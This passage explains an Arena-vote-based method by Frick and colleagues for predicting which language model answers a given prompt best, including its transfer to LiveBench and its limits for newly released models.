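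Frick and colleagues' method depends on Arena's voters, and its predictions may be poor for prompts unlike those in its training data. It transferred fairly well, though, to LiveBench, a set of questions with checkable answers, where choosing a model for each question this way scored higher than using any one of the compared models throughout. A newly released model has no score until people have voted on its answers and the predictor has been trained on those votes, so a developer choosing between unreleased versions would still have to run the comparisons.
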